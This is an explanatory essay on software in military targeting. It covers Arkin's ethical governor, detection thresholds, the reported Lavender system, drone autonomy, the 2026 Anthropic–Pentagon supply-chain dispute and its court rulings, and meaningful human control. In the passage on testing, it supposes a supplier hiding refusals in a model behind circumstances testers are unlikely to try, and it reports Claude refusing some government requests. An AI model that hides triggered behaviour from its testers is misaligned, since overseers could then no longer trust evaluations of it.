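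The priorities in targeting software have three sources. The law of war sets the outer limits. Rules of engagement, an armed force's own orders about when its members may use force, are often stricter. Within those limits, the commander decides what the attack should achieve, such as keeping supplies from reaching a bridge.

Three principles of the law of war matter most here:

- Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian property.
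- Proportionality means that they must not attack if they expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
- Precaution means that they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Suppose an enemy tank is parked beside a busy bakery. Distinction allows an attack on the tank but not on the bakery. Proportionality requires the commander to compare the likely deaths among the customers with the value of destroying the tank. Precaution may require waiting until the bakery closes, if the tank is likely to stay there.

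### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, tried to turn such rules into a program in research that the US Army helped to fund. By 2009, his team had built a prototype and run it in a simulator. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself, and works as follows:

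1. Before the mission, people write the rules as constraints. A prohibition says when the robot must not fire, and an obligation says when its orders require it to fire.
2. During the mission, the software turns sensor data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone". It also estimates how certain it is that the target is what it seems to be.
3. The governor checks the prohibitions. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack.
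4. It then looks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If there is none, it blocks the attack even though the law would allow it.
5. Finally, it tries out different weapons and release points, estimates the collateral damage from each, and looks for the least harmful combination that would still destroy the target.

Besides passing the checks in steps 3 and 4, an attack must meet two numerical conditions:

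p ≥ τ and D ≤ L(n)

Here p is the estimated certainty about the target and τ is the minimum certainty, which people set before the mission. D is the estimated collateral damage, and L(n) is the most that the rules allow for a target of military importance n. In the prototype, n ran from 1 to 5. The governor allowed no collateral damage when n was 1 and a high level when n was 5.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery inside the permitted zone, but the governor blocked the attack because cultural sites were protected. The scene was based on American forces' decision in 2006 not to bomb a Taliban funeral. In another simulation, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would damage neither building but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack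 because the convoy's assigned importance permitted some collateral damage. The team had made up the importance levels and weapon effects, so the test showed only that the program could apply such numbers, not that they were right.

A second program records who is responsible. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes how the operator logs in, accepts each obligation separately and types their name to authorise the mission. The operator can stop the robot from firing at any time, using what Arkin described to Communications of the ACM as "a big red button". To make the robot fire when the governor has refused, two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must enter separate codes after the program has shown them which rules they would be breaking. The program then reports the override to military lawyers and international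 authorities. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave out this override, so that the robot could err only by not firing.

They also assign responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code, which is easier because the rules are explicit. They excluded trained neural networks from the parts of the program that apply the rules, since nobody can check a network the way they can check a written prohibition. But they assumed that the robot could recognise its targets accurately. If it mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, the governor may apply every rule correctly and still approve the attack.

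### Would a robot obey the law better than a soldier?

Arkin thinks robots could eventually kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot first out of fear. A robot does not need to protect itself, so its designers can program it to wait, even if it may be destroyed. It also feels no anger at the death of a comrade.

Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, agree that the robot only has to do better than people. They cite a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10 per cent admitted mistreating a civilian unnecessarily, and fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. The survey shows how much room there is for improvement, but not that robots would bring it about. The governor controls only shooting, and much of the mistreatment may have happened at checkpoints or in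 searches. Robots also fail in ways that soldiers do not. Lin and colleagues mention a robotic cannon that malfunctioned in South Africa in 2007 and killed nine soldiers on its own side.

Distinction may be harder for a machine than Arkin's simulations suggest. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) reports the roboticist Noel Sharkey's objection that sensors might show that something is human but not much else. Cameras and recognition software have improved a great deal since then, but better images can't solve the whole problem. A shepherd may carry a rifle, and a fighter may be trying to surrender. Software can recognise the rifle and still be wrong about whether its owner is a lawful target. Robert Sparrow concludes in *Robots and respect* that using autonomous weapons against insurgents or infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. He does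 not think the weapons are inherently incapable of distinction, and he accepts that limited uses against particular kinds of target could be ethical. A warship at sea, for example, is much easier to identify than an insurgent in a market.

### Can a formula judge proportionality?

Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. The advantage also depends on the commander's plans. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal on the morning of an enemy advance and almost nothing after the enemy has crossed. Arkin's governor doesn't solve this problem, because people enter the importance of each target and the collateral damage allowed at each level of importance. If they rate the bridge 4 at dawn and the enemy crosses at noon, the rating remains 4 until somebody changes it.

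The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a more general objection, which Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) summarises. They argue that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce that judgement to a list of rules, and that people cannot do this because even carefully written rules will sometimes be plainly wrong to follow.

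Philosophical Disquisitions replies that a machine might learn moral judgement from a large set of examples instead of following written rules. But Arkin's team excluded this kind of learning, so a weapon that used it to avoid the philosophers' objection would be harder to inspect. The other reply is that a machine without moral judgement may still make fewer mistakes. Suppose a soldier with sound judgement chooses the wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, while a machine does so 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 attacks, the soldier hits 200 wrong targets and the machine hits 50, and his understanding of morality is hard to offer the victims' families as a justification for the extra 150.

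Purves, Jenkins and Strawser answer that someone who kills in war should act for the right reasons, as well as get good results. They compare the machine to a sociopath who obeys every rule of war but is unmoved by the value of human life. Many people would object to sending him to fight. On their view, the same objection applies to a machine, however accurate, because it does not act for reasons at all. But they accept that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh this objection.

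In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022), Garry Young responds to the objection that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons. He argues that they cannot act for the wrong ones either, whereas real soldiers may kill out of hatred or revenge. He thinks that, on reasons alone, machines are preferable to ordinary troops and worse only than ideal ones. Simpson also rejects the objection in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024).

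The objection that autonomous weapons don't act for reasons depends largely on whether this matters when the commander has good reasons. Nobody asks for an artillery shell's reasons, because the gun crew and their officer chose where to send it. An officer who sends a weapon to destroy any tank in a valley also has a reason, but it concerns tanks in general, not the particular tank the software later picks. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think this difference matters, and they accept the awkward consequence that a landmine able to recognise and spare civilians would be open to a moral objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine, which kills whoever steps on it. They add that the discriminating mine might still be better overall. If so, their objection is a reason to demand a large benefit from autonomous weapons, but not enough by itself to ban them.

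### Where to set the threshold

The minimum certainty τ in Arkin's governor affects both how many military targets are missed and how many civilian ones are wrongly flagged, although it looks like a technical setting. In an invented example, 1,000 vehicles use a road near the front, and 20 of them are military. The army can choose between two thresholds for its recognition software. The lenient one flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and 2 per cent of civilian ones, while the strict one flags 70 per cent and 0.2 per cent.

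| Threshold | Military vehicles flagged, out of 20 | Civilian vehicles flagged, out of 980 | Civilian share of all flagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 19 | about 20 | about half |
| Strict | 14 | about 2 | about one in eight |

A developer could truthfully advertise the lenient version as 98 per cent accurate, because it classifies about 980 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. But a program that never flagged anything would be just as accurate. A vehicle flagged by the lenient version has only about a one in two chance of being military, but an officer who hears "98 per cent" may think it is almost certain to be.

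If the army attacks every flagged vehicle, it destroys five more military vehicles and about 18 more civilian ones with the lenient threshold than with the strict one. Whoever chooses the lenient threshold accepts the loss of three or four civilian vehicles, and probably the people in them, for each extra military vehicle destroyed. This resembles the developer's choice of how much a second of a passenger's time should count against a cyclist's safety, and a person can make either choice without ever seeing it expressed in lives.

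The law treats these deaths differently from those of the customers at the bakery. The commander who attacks the tank knows civilians are nearby and judges whether the harm to them would be excessive. But a civilian driver whose car the software has flagged is the target. The army can't justify this by pointing to the 19 military vehicles, because the principle of distinction prohibits attacking civilians in exchange for destroying tanks. It has to verify the targets, for example by sending another drone to look at them. The law does not set a required percentage of certainty, so someone has to choose that too.

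The same threshold can also give very different results on another road. If only 2 of the 1,000 vehicles are military, the lenient setting flags about 2 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so ten out of eleven flagged vehicles are civilian. To choose a threshold sensibly, a commander therefore needs to know the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and roughly how many vehicles in the area are military. The developer may know the first two from its own trials, but they may change when the enemy starts using camouflage or civilian trucks. The third is a matter for military intelligence, and quite possibly nobody involved knows all three.

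Someone also has to decide what the software should look for. Bellaby describes American "signature strikes", in which attackers target people whose behaviour fits a pattern they associate with militants, without knowing who those people are. If groups of armed men fit the pattern, for instance, wedding guests may fit it too in a region where men usually carry guns. A very strict threshold would not prevent this mistake, because the guests really would match the pattern.

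### Lavender

The best-known public account of such settings in use comes from the war in Gaza. Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published in +972 Magazine in April, describes an Israeli system based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. Lavender reportedly gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people, according to Fortune (2024). It was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved and carried out the attacks.

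The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake, though we cannot work out from this how many of them the army attacked. The rate reportedly came from a check of several hundred names, and would apply to the rest only if they were similar and the settings stayed the same. One officer told +972 Magazine that the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. At times the definition was so broad that the system picked out police officers and civil-defence workers.

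Human review was reportedly brief. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes an officer who spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian, so the review could not have corrected most errors of this kind.

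The officers also described limits on civilian deaths. Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians for every junior Hamas* (2024) reports that the army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one low-ranking operative. The officers said it had sometimes authorised more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander.

The army denied much of this. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, it rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said its rules required analysts to examine each identification independently. It had acknowledged the previous November that it used automatic tools to produce targets quickly. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) presents both accounts and quotes critics who think such systems are meant for "target expansion, not refinement".

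A separate New York Times investigation, published in December 2024, described an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack on Israel, that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes risking up to 20 civilians. According to Ynetnews, officers in earlier operations approved most strikes only if they expected no civilian casualties, though they sometimes accepted up to five and rarely ten or more. Three officers told the Times that some units treated a person as a confirmed militant simply because he was on Lavender's list.

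The Israeli army, the IDF (2025), replied that human analysts always identify the targets, and that relying on the list alone would breach its procedures. It said it knew of no such cases but could not investigate claims from unnamed sources. It also denied giving officers general permission to endanger 20 civilians, or ever approving an attack on a single commander that it expected to endanger more than 100 people. According to the IDF, a limit on expected casualties determines how senior the approving officer must be, and every commander must still judge whether the strike is proportionate.

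Even if the army is right about this, raising the limit changes how it fights. An attack that would probably kill 15 civilians has to go to a higher command if the limit is 5, but a mid-ranking officer can approve it if the limit is 20, perhaps with many other strikes waiting for a decision. The army presented its adjustments as a response to an emergency, and an army under attack may well have to let lower-ranking officers make more decisions. But whoever sets the limit is then making policy for thousands of strikes.

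The casualty estimates raise a similar problem, because officers sometimes estimated the number of people in a building from how much of the neighbourhood had been evacuated. If 40 people normally live in a building and three-quarters of the neighbourhood has left, the estimate is 10, even if all 40 are still there. The IDF called the criticism of this practice partial and flawed, and said that it used whatever information was reasonably available. It accepted that officers could not use some of their methods for assessing casualties in certain phases of the war.

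Both sides agree that software helped to find targets and that people approved the strikes, but they disagree about how carefully those people checked the software's suggestions. The newspaper's findings make the original report more credible, since a second group of journalists heard similar things from officers. But neither investigation shows how often officers skipped the checks, and outsiders cannot test the 10 per cent error rate without the army's records.

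### What drones in use can do

Software has taken over parts of the attack more gradually in the war in Ukraine, where a typical drone strike still needs several people. For many crews, the most important automation covers the end of the flight, when jamming is likely to cut the radio link. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that reach their targets from 10 or 20 per cent to 70 or 80. Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the American definition because a person chose the target.

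Some weapons go further, including a few that are decades old. The table covers the main types.

| Weapon | What the software does | Who decides what it may attack |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with guidance for the end of its flight | Follows a marked target | The pilot, who chooses the individual target |
| Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun | Detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles | The designers, who set the criteria, and the crew, who switch it to automatic |
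| Harpy, an Israeli loitering weapon | Searches an area and dives at a radar that is transmitting | The people who program the types of radar and the search area |
| Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone | Recognises types of military equipment and can reportedly attack without an operator | The developer, through the training data, and the unit that launches it |

Bellaby classifies Phalanx and Harpy as semi-autonomous, but both can select a target after a person has activated them, so they are autonomous weapons in the sense used here. Their autonomy is less worrying than it may sound, because few civilian objects behave like an incoming missile or a military radar. Harpy can still hit people near the radar it attacks, and its software can't determine whether the attack would be proportionate.

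The Saker Scout drone has to recognise objects by their appearance, which is harder. Its developer said in 2023 that the drone could identify 64 types of Russian equipment and had carried out attacks without an operator on a small scale. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Both claims come from parties to the war, the first from the company that sells the drone, and neither shows how accurate the drones are.

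For drones like these, the list of recognisable targets may matter more than the threshold. A tank is almost always a military target, but soldiers on both sides also drive ordinary pickup trucks. If a developer adds pickups to the list, the drone can find more enemy vehicles, but it can also mistake a farmer's truck for a military one. A commander who receives the new version as a routine update may not realise that the developer made that choice.

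## The dispute between suppliers and armed forces over limits on use

An armed force that buys software may want to use it in ways the supplier forbids. The best-documented dispute of this kind is between the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, and Anthropic, which develops Claude.

Claude is a language model that produces text and computer code and can operate other programs. It can do some of the work that leads up to a strike. In March 2026, the Washington Post reported that Claude, running inside a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, had suggested and ranked targets for American strikes on Iran. People were still approving the attacks. If software sent such a list straight to drones that attacked without anyone's approval, the language model would be the part of an autonomous weapon that selects the targets. The contract clause at the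 centre of the dispute also applies to any AI service the department buys.

### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which most accounts call fully autonomous weapons. The department knew about these restrictions when it gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

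In autumn 2025, the department wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials in a memorandum to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the restrictions.

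On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court later doubted that the same company could be both a danger to national security and essential to it, though a product can be valuable even if its supplier's terms are a problem.

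Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two different statutes. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for Hegseth, still emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic sued on 9 March, challenging the designation under one statute in a federal district court in California and under the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

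### What Anthropic could control after delivery

Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case on 27 August, described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude and how far each applies to Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers.

Suppose an analyst asks Claude to choose which of 12 vehicles a drone should attack, and nobody will check the answer. Training could make the model refuse. A safeguard that monitors use in real time could detect the request and intervene. If a contract is the only limit, the analyst gets an answer and the department breaks its promise, and Anthropic may never find out.

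| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic trains models specially for national-security work |
| Real-time safeguards | Detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for each request, which Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Contract | Full usage policy | Fewer restrictions, but a ban on the two disputed uses |

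The judge found that the military usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see the department's requests to Claude. After delivering a model, the company could not access it, alter it or shut it down. It could only train a replacement, which the department would test before deciding whether to install it. Anthropic had therefore used one of the five powers of control, the power to write the software, but kept none of the others over a delivered model.

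These findings rest largely on sworn statements by Anthropic's staff, but the government did not dispute them and stopped claiming that the company could interfere during an operation. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build something into a future model before delivery.

Testing can reduce that risk but not remove it. If testers give a new model 1,000 requests typical of its future work and it refuses none, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it would refuse fewer than 0.3 per cent of such requests. If the armed forces sent it 10,000 requests a day, it might still refuse up to 30 of them. A supplier could also hide a refusal by tying it to circumstances that testers are unlikely to try, much as Volkswagen's software changed the engine's settings once it determined that the car was not undergoing an emissions test. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier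 in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's case therefore depended on whether it could trust Anthropic in particular.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The statute in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it. The judge held that this covers covert attacks, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had penalized the company without first giving it a chance to respond. In her view, the department was free to choose another supplier, but not to impose these wider penalties.

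The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers acts by "any person" and uses "otherwise manipulate" where the other statute has "otherwise subvert". Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that he saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law covers what a supplier does to its product, whatever the motive.

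The majority pointed to occasions when Claude had refused government requests. In the incident the government cited repeatedly in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority also cited a disagreement about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned that use, but Amodei told the department that the company did not object to it. Katsas still thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

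The two courts agreed about much of the technology. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that in the D.C. case the government had also dropped its claim about interference after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It inferred that a company willing to forbid a use by contract might also train a future model to refuse it. That is possible, but the department could discover the refusal in its own tests before installing the model.

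Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. Courts often read lists this way. A sign that bans "knives, guns and other objects" from a courtroom presumably doesn't ban umbrellas. Henderson also warned that a contractor must now agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority replied that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat.

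The majority's reading covers a great many products. The National Law Review suggests that an ordinary online service could qualify because its supplier can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. A drone developer that refused to add pickup trucks to the list of targets its software recognises might also qualify, as might a contractor that supplied Arkin's ethical governor without an override. The department would still have to find that the risk was significant and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But the majority required little on the second point, since it allowed Hegseth to make a "clean break" with Anthropic without examining system by system where Claude caused a problem.

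The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the majority observes that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing government business, and that the department acted only when negotiations broke down. The California judge observed that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and that Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology". The ultimatum of 24 February supports the majority's view, because it made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted the clause. But the government told the California court that it would worry about hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract said, so accepting the clause might not have removed the supposed risk.

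The California ruling in Anthropic's favour set aside the broadest measures, including the ban on contractors doing any business with the company. The D.C. ruling leaves in force the order that keeps Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) thought the court would probably grant the request, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

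### The state's argument

The statutes determine what the department may do to a supplier. Whether suppliers should restrict military uses at all is a separate question, and the case for the state can be put in four steps:

1. People whom the public can hold to account should decide when and how a country uses force.
2. In a democracy, those people are elected leaders and the officials they appoint, not the managers of a company.
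3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use of software can prevent an operation that those leaders have chosen.
4. Suppliers should therefore not forbid lawful military uses of their software.

AFPI, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. case. Joel Thayer of AFPI says a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but should not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Michael told the court in California that Anthropic had offered to make exceptions to its restrictions if the department called for authorisation in real time. A ship's crew with 90 seconds before a missile arrives would hardly have time to do so. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but an exception that needs the company's approval gives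 it a say in the operation concerned.

Suppliers have made such decisions before. In 2022, Ukraine asked SpaceX to switch on its Starlink satellite service near Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, refused, saying he did not want SpaceX to take part in a major escalation.

The best reply is that the third step is true only if the armed force has no good alternative. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of which had ever raised such concerns. If so, Anthropic's refusal does not stop an operation, because officers can use another company's model. A restriction written into the contract also gives the department time to switch. Ukraine, by contrast, had no comparable satellite service to turn to. But the department depended on Anthropic to some extent for a few months. The company had been the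 first leading AI developer to put models on classified networks, and the department gave itself 180 days to remove them. An operation in those months might have had to go ahead without a tool its planners were used to.

### The supplier's argument

Anthropic's position can also be put in four steps:

1. The maker of a product often knows best where it fails.
2. A company may decline to sell its product for a use that it considers unsafe or wrong.
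3. A lawful use can still be unsafe or wrong.
4. A company may therefore sell its product on condition that the customer avoids certain lawful uses, and a customer who dislikes the condition can buy elsewhere.

Surveillance is Anthropic's best example for the third step. American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. One record shows very little, but software could combine millions of them into a daily account of where each person went and whom they met. Each purchase may be lawful, but legislators never approved the result. With weapons, the main reason a lawful use might be unsafe is that the model is unreliable. US policy does not require a person to approve each target, so the department could lawfully let an unreliable model choose targets if its own reviewers were too optimistic about it. Amodei has accepted that fully autonomous weapons may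 one day be critical to national defence, but he objects that today's models make too many mistakes.

One reply is that a developer who knows Claude's error rate may still not know whether using it would be a mistake, because only the army is likely to know whether its exhausted soldiers do worse. The developer's knowledge is therefore a good reason for it to disclose its test results and warn against risky uses, but a weaker reason to let it forbid them. However, an army that urgently wants a capability may ignore a warning, and the civilians who would suffer from its mistakes are not parties to the contract.

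The reply about who fills the gaps in the law is harder to answer. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress can change it. Until then, a company that writes its own restrictions is imposing its own values, and the next company may have different ones. Another supplier could forbid the use of its software to defend an ally that its chief executive dislikes. People who welcome Anthropic's restrictions but would object to that one are relying on their agreement with Anthropic rather than on a general right of suppliers to set limits. A defender of suppliers can accept this and still hold that either company may refuse to sell, as long as neither is the only source.

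Both sides agree that the department may stop buying Claude. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could do this instead of labeling the company a supply risk, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The department answers that Claude could still reach its systems inside other contractors' products. It could prohibit Claude in particular systems, such as those that select targets, while allowing a contractor to use it for accounting. In practice, then, the two sides disagree about how far the government may go beyond refusing to buy Claude.

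### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's statement on 27 February. The published terms allow the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. They also bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed, so the department cannot loosen the restriction by rewriting its policy. After criticism, the company added in March that nobody may intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

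OpenAI relies more on where its software runs to limit how it is used. It supplies the models only through the cloud, on servers where it operates its own safeguards, and some of its security-cleared staff stay involved. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a server, so it cannot use the model to choose a target in the last seconds of flight. But the model could still help draw up the list of targets before the drone takes off. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was criticising a rival that had just won the business his company was losing.

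Google has changed its position more than once. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. The company decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. In April 2026, it reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, the models should not be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The terms also give Google no right to veto lawful operations, and require it to adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

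| Supplier | Lawful uses that the contract rules out | Who can change the safeguards after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the ban | Lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Nobody can change a delivered model; the department decides whether to install a new one |
| OpenAI | Intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | OpenAI, on the cloud servers |
| Google, as reported | Probably none that Google could enforce | Google, at the government's request |

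Anthropic's contract had the strictest terms, but it gave the company less technical control than OpenAI keeps under looser ones. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the safeguards OpenAI runs would probably also count as a way of manipulating its product, but the department has not objected to them. The statute allows but does not require officials to exclude a supplier, so a company's position depends partly on whether officials trust it.

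### Dependence on Palantir

Google's withdrawal in 2018 did not stop Project Maven, because other companies took over the work. This suggests that a supplier cannot block a project by refusing to work on it when the customer has alternatives. Moving the programme from one company to another has since become harder. Palantir built what is now the Maven Smart System, which gathers satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports on one map, marks possible targets and helps officers assign them to units. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in one Army corps could use it to do targeting work that took about 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon raised the limit on its main contract for the system from $480 million in 2024 to about $1.3 billion in 2025.

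Palantir owns the software, while the government owns the data it enters. The company supports the department's position on lawful use, so they have no dispute like Anthropic's. But an army that has 20 trained people in place of 2,000 can't easily go back to working without the system, which gives Palantir a strong position when the contract comes up for renewal. A company that accepts every lawful use can therefore gain more power over its customer than one that refuses two such uses, though it would probably use that power to influence prices and schedules rather than targets.

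Dependence on suppliers can also limit an army's ability to inspect its software. In September 2025, the Army's chief technology officer assessed a prototype battlefield network that Anduril, Palantir and other companies were building. He wrote that the Army could not control who saw what on the network, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Nobody had restricted the Army's use of the software, which was meant to carry its orders, but the Army still lacked control over it. The Army later said that it had dealt with the problems.

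### The right to repair

American forces have a much older quarrel with suppliers over fixing their own equipment. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll has complained about a small control knob on the Black Hawk helicopter. The Army could make one for about $15, but the manufacturer would sell only the whole assembly, for $47,000. In June 2025, Navy Secretary John Phelan told senators that most of the ovens on the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* had been broken while sailors who could have repaired them waited for a contractor.

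The forces often lack the technical drawings, diagnostic software or legal permission to do such work. Under American procurement rules, the government's rights to technical data depend largely on who paid to develop the item. Officials have often failed to order the data when they bought the machine, and contractors charge heavily for it later. The missing items for a military robot may include the source code and the signing key. If the enemy then repainted its lorries and a unit's drones stopped recognising them, the unit would have to wait for the developer to retrain the software. A clause allowing "any lawful use" would not help, because it does not give the unit the means to change the software.

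In April 2025, Hegseth told the Army to seek a right to repair in its contracts. Senators from both parties proposed to require this by law, but Congress left the provision out of the annual defence bill that December, after contractors lobbied against it. The contractors argued that they would invest less in new designs if they had to hand over trade secrets, and that bad repairs could be dangerous. That is true of repairs to a jet engine or a guidance system, but much less so of repairs to an oven. The government could pay for the information it needs in the original contract, while several companies are still competing for the work.

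Foreign buyers of American weapons usually have even less access. In February 2026, Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, was asked whether European countries could keep flying their F-35 fighters without American software updates. He replied that it was possible to "jailbreak" an F-35, just like an iPhone.

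## Meaningful human control

A ban on fully autonomous weapons, such as the one in Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, keeps a person involved in each attack. It doesn't specify what that person has to know or how much time they must have to think. An officer who presses a button whenever the software signals that it has found a target is involved in each attack but exercises no judgment.

The British campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over weapons in about 2013. Many governments liked the phrase, but few could say what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to give it a meaning that engineers and lawmakers could use. They argue that a person who is present may influence only a minor part of what happens, or may have too little information to use that influence well. Even someone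 with real power over a machine may misjudge what it can do.

### Tracking and tracing

Their account starts from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action only if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man may know he should help someone in the street but be unable to leave his house, because his phobia does not respond to that reason. A brainwashed woman responds to reasons, but they are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robot as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions called tracking and tracing.

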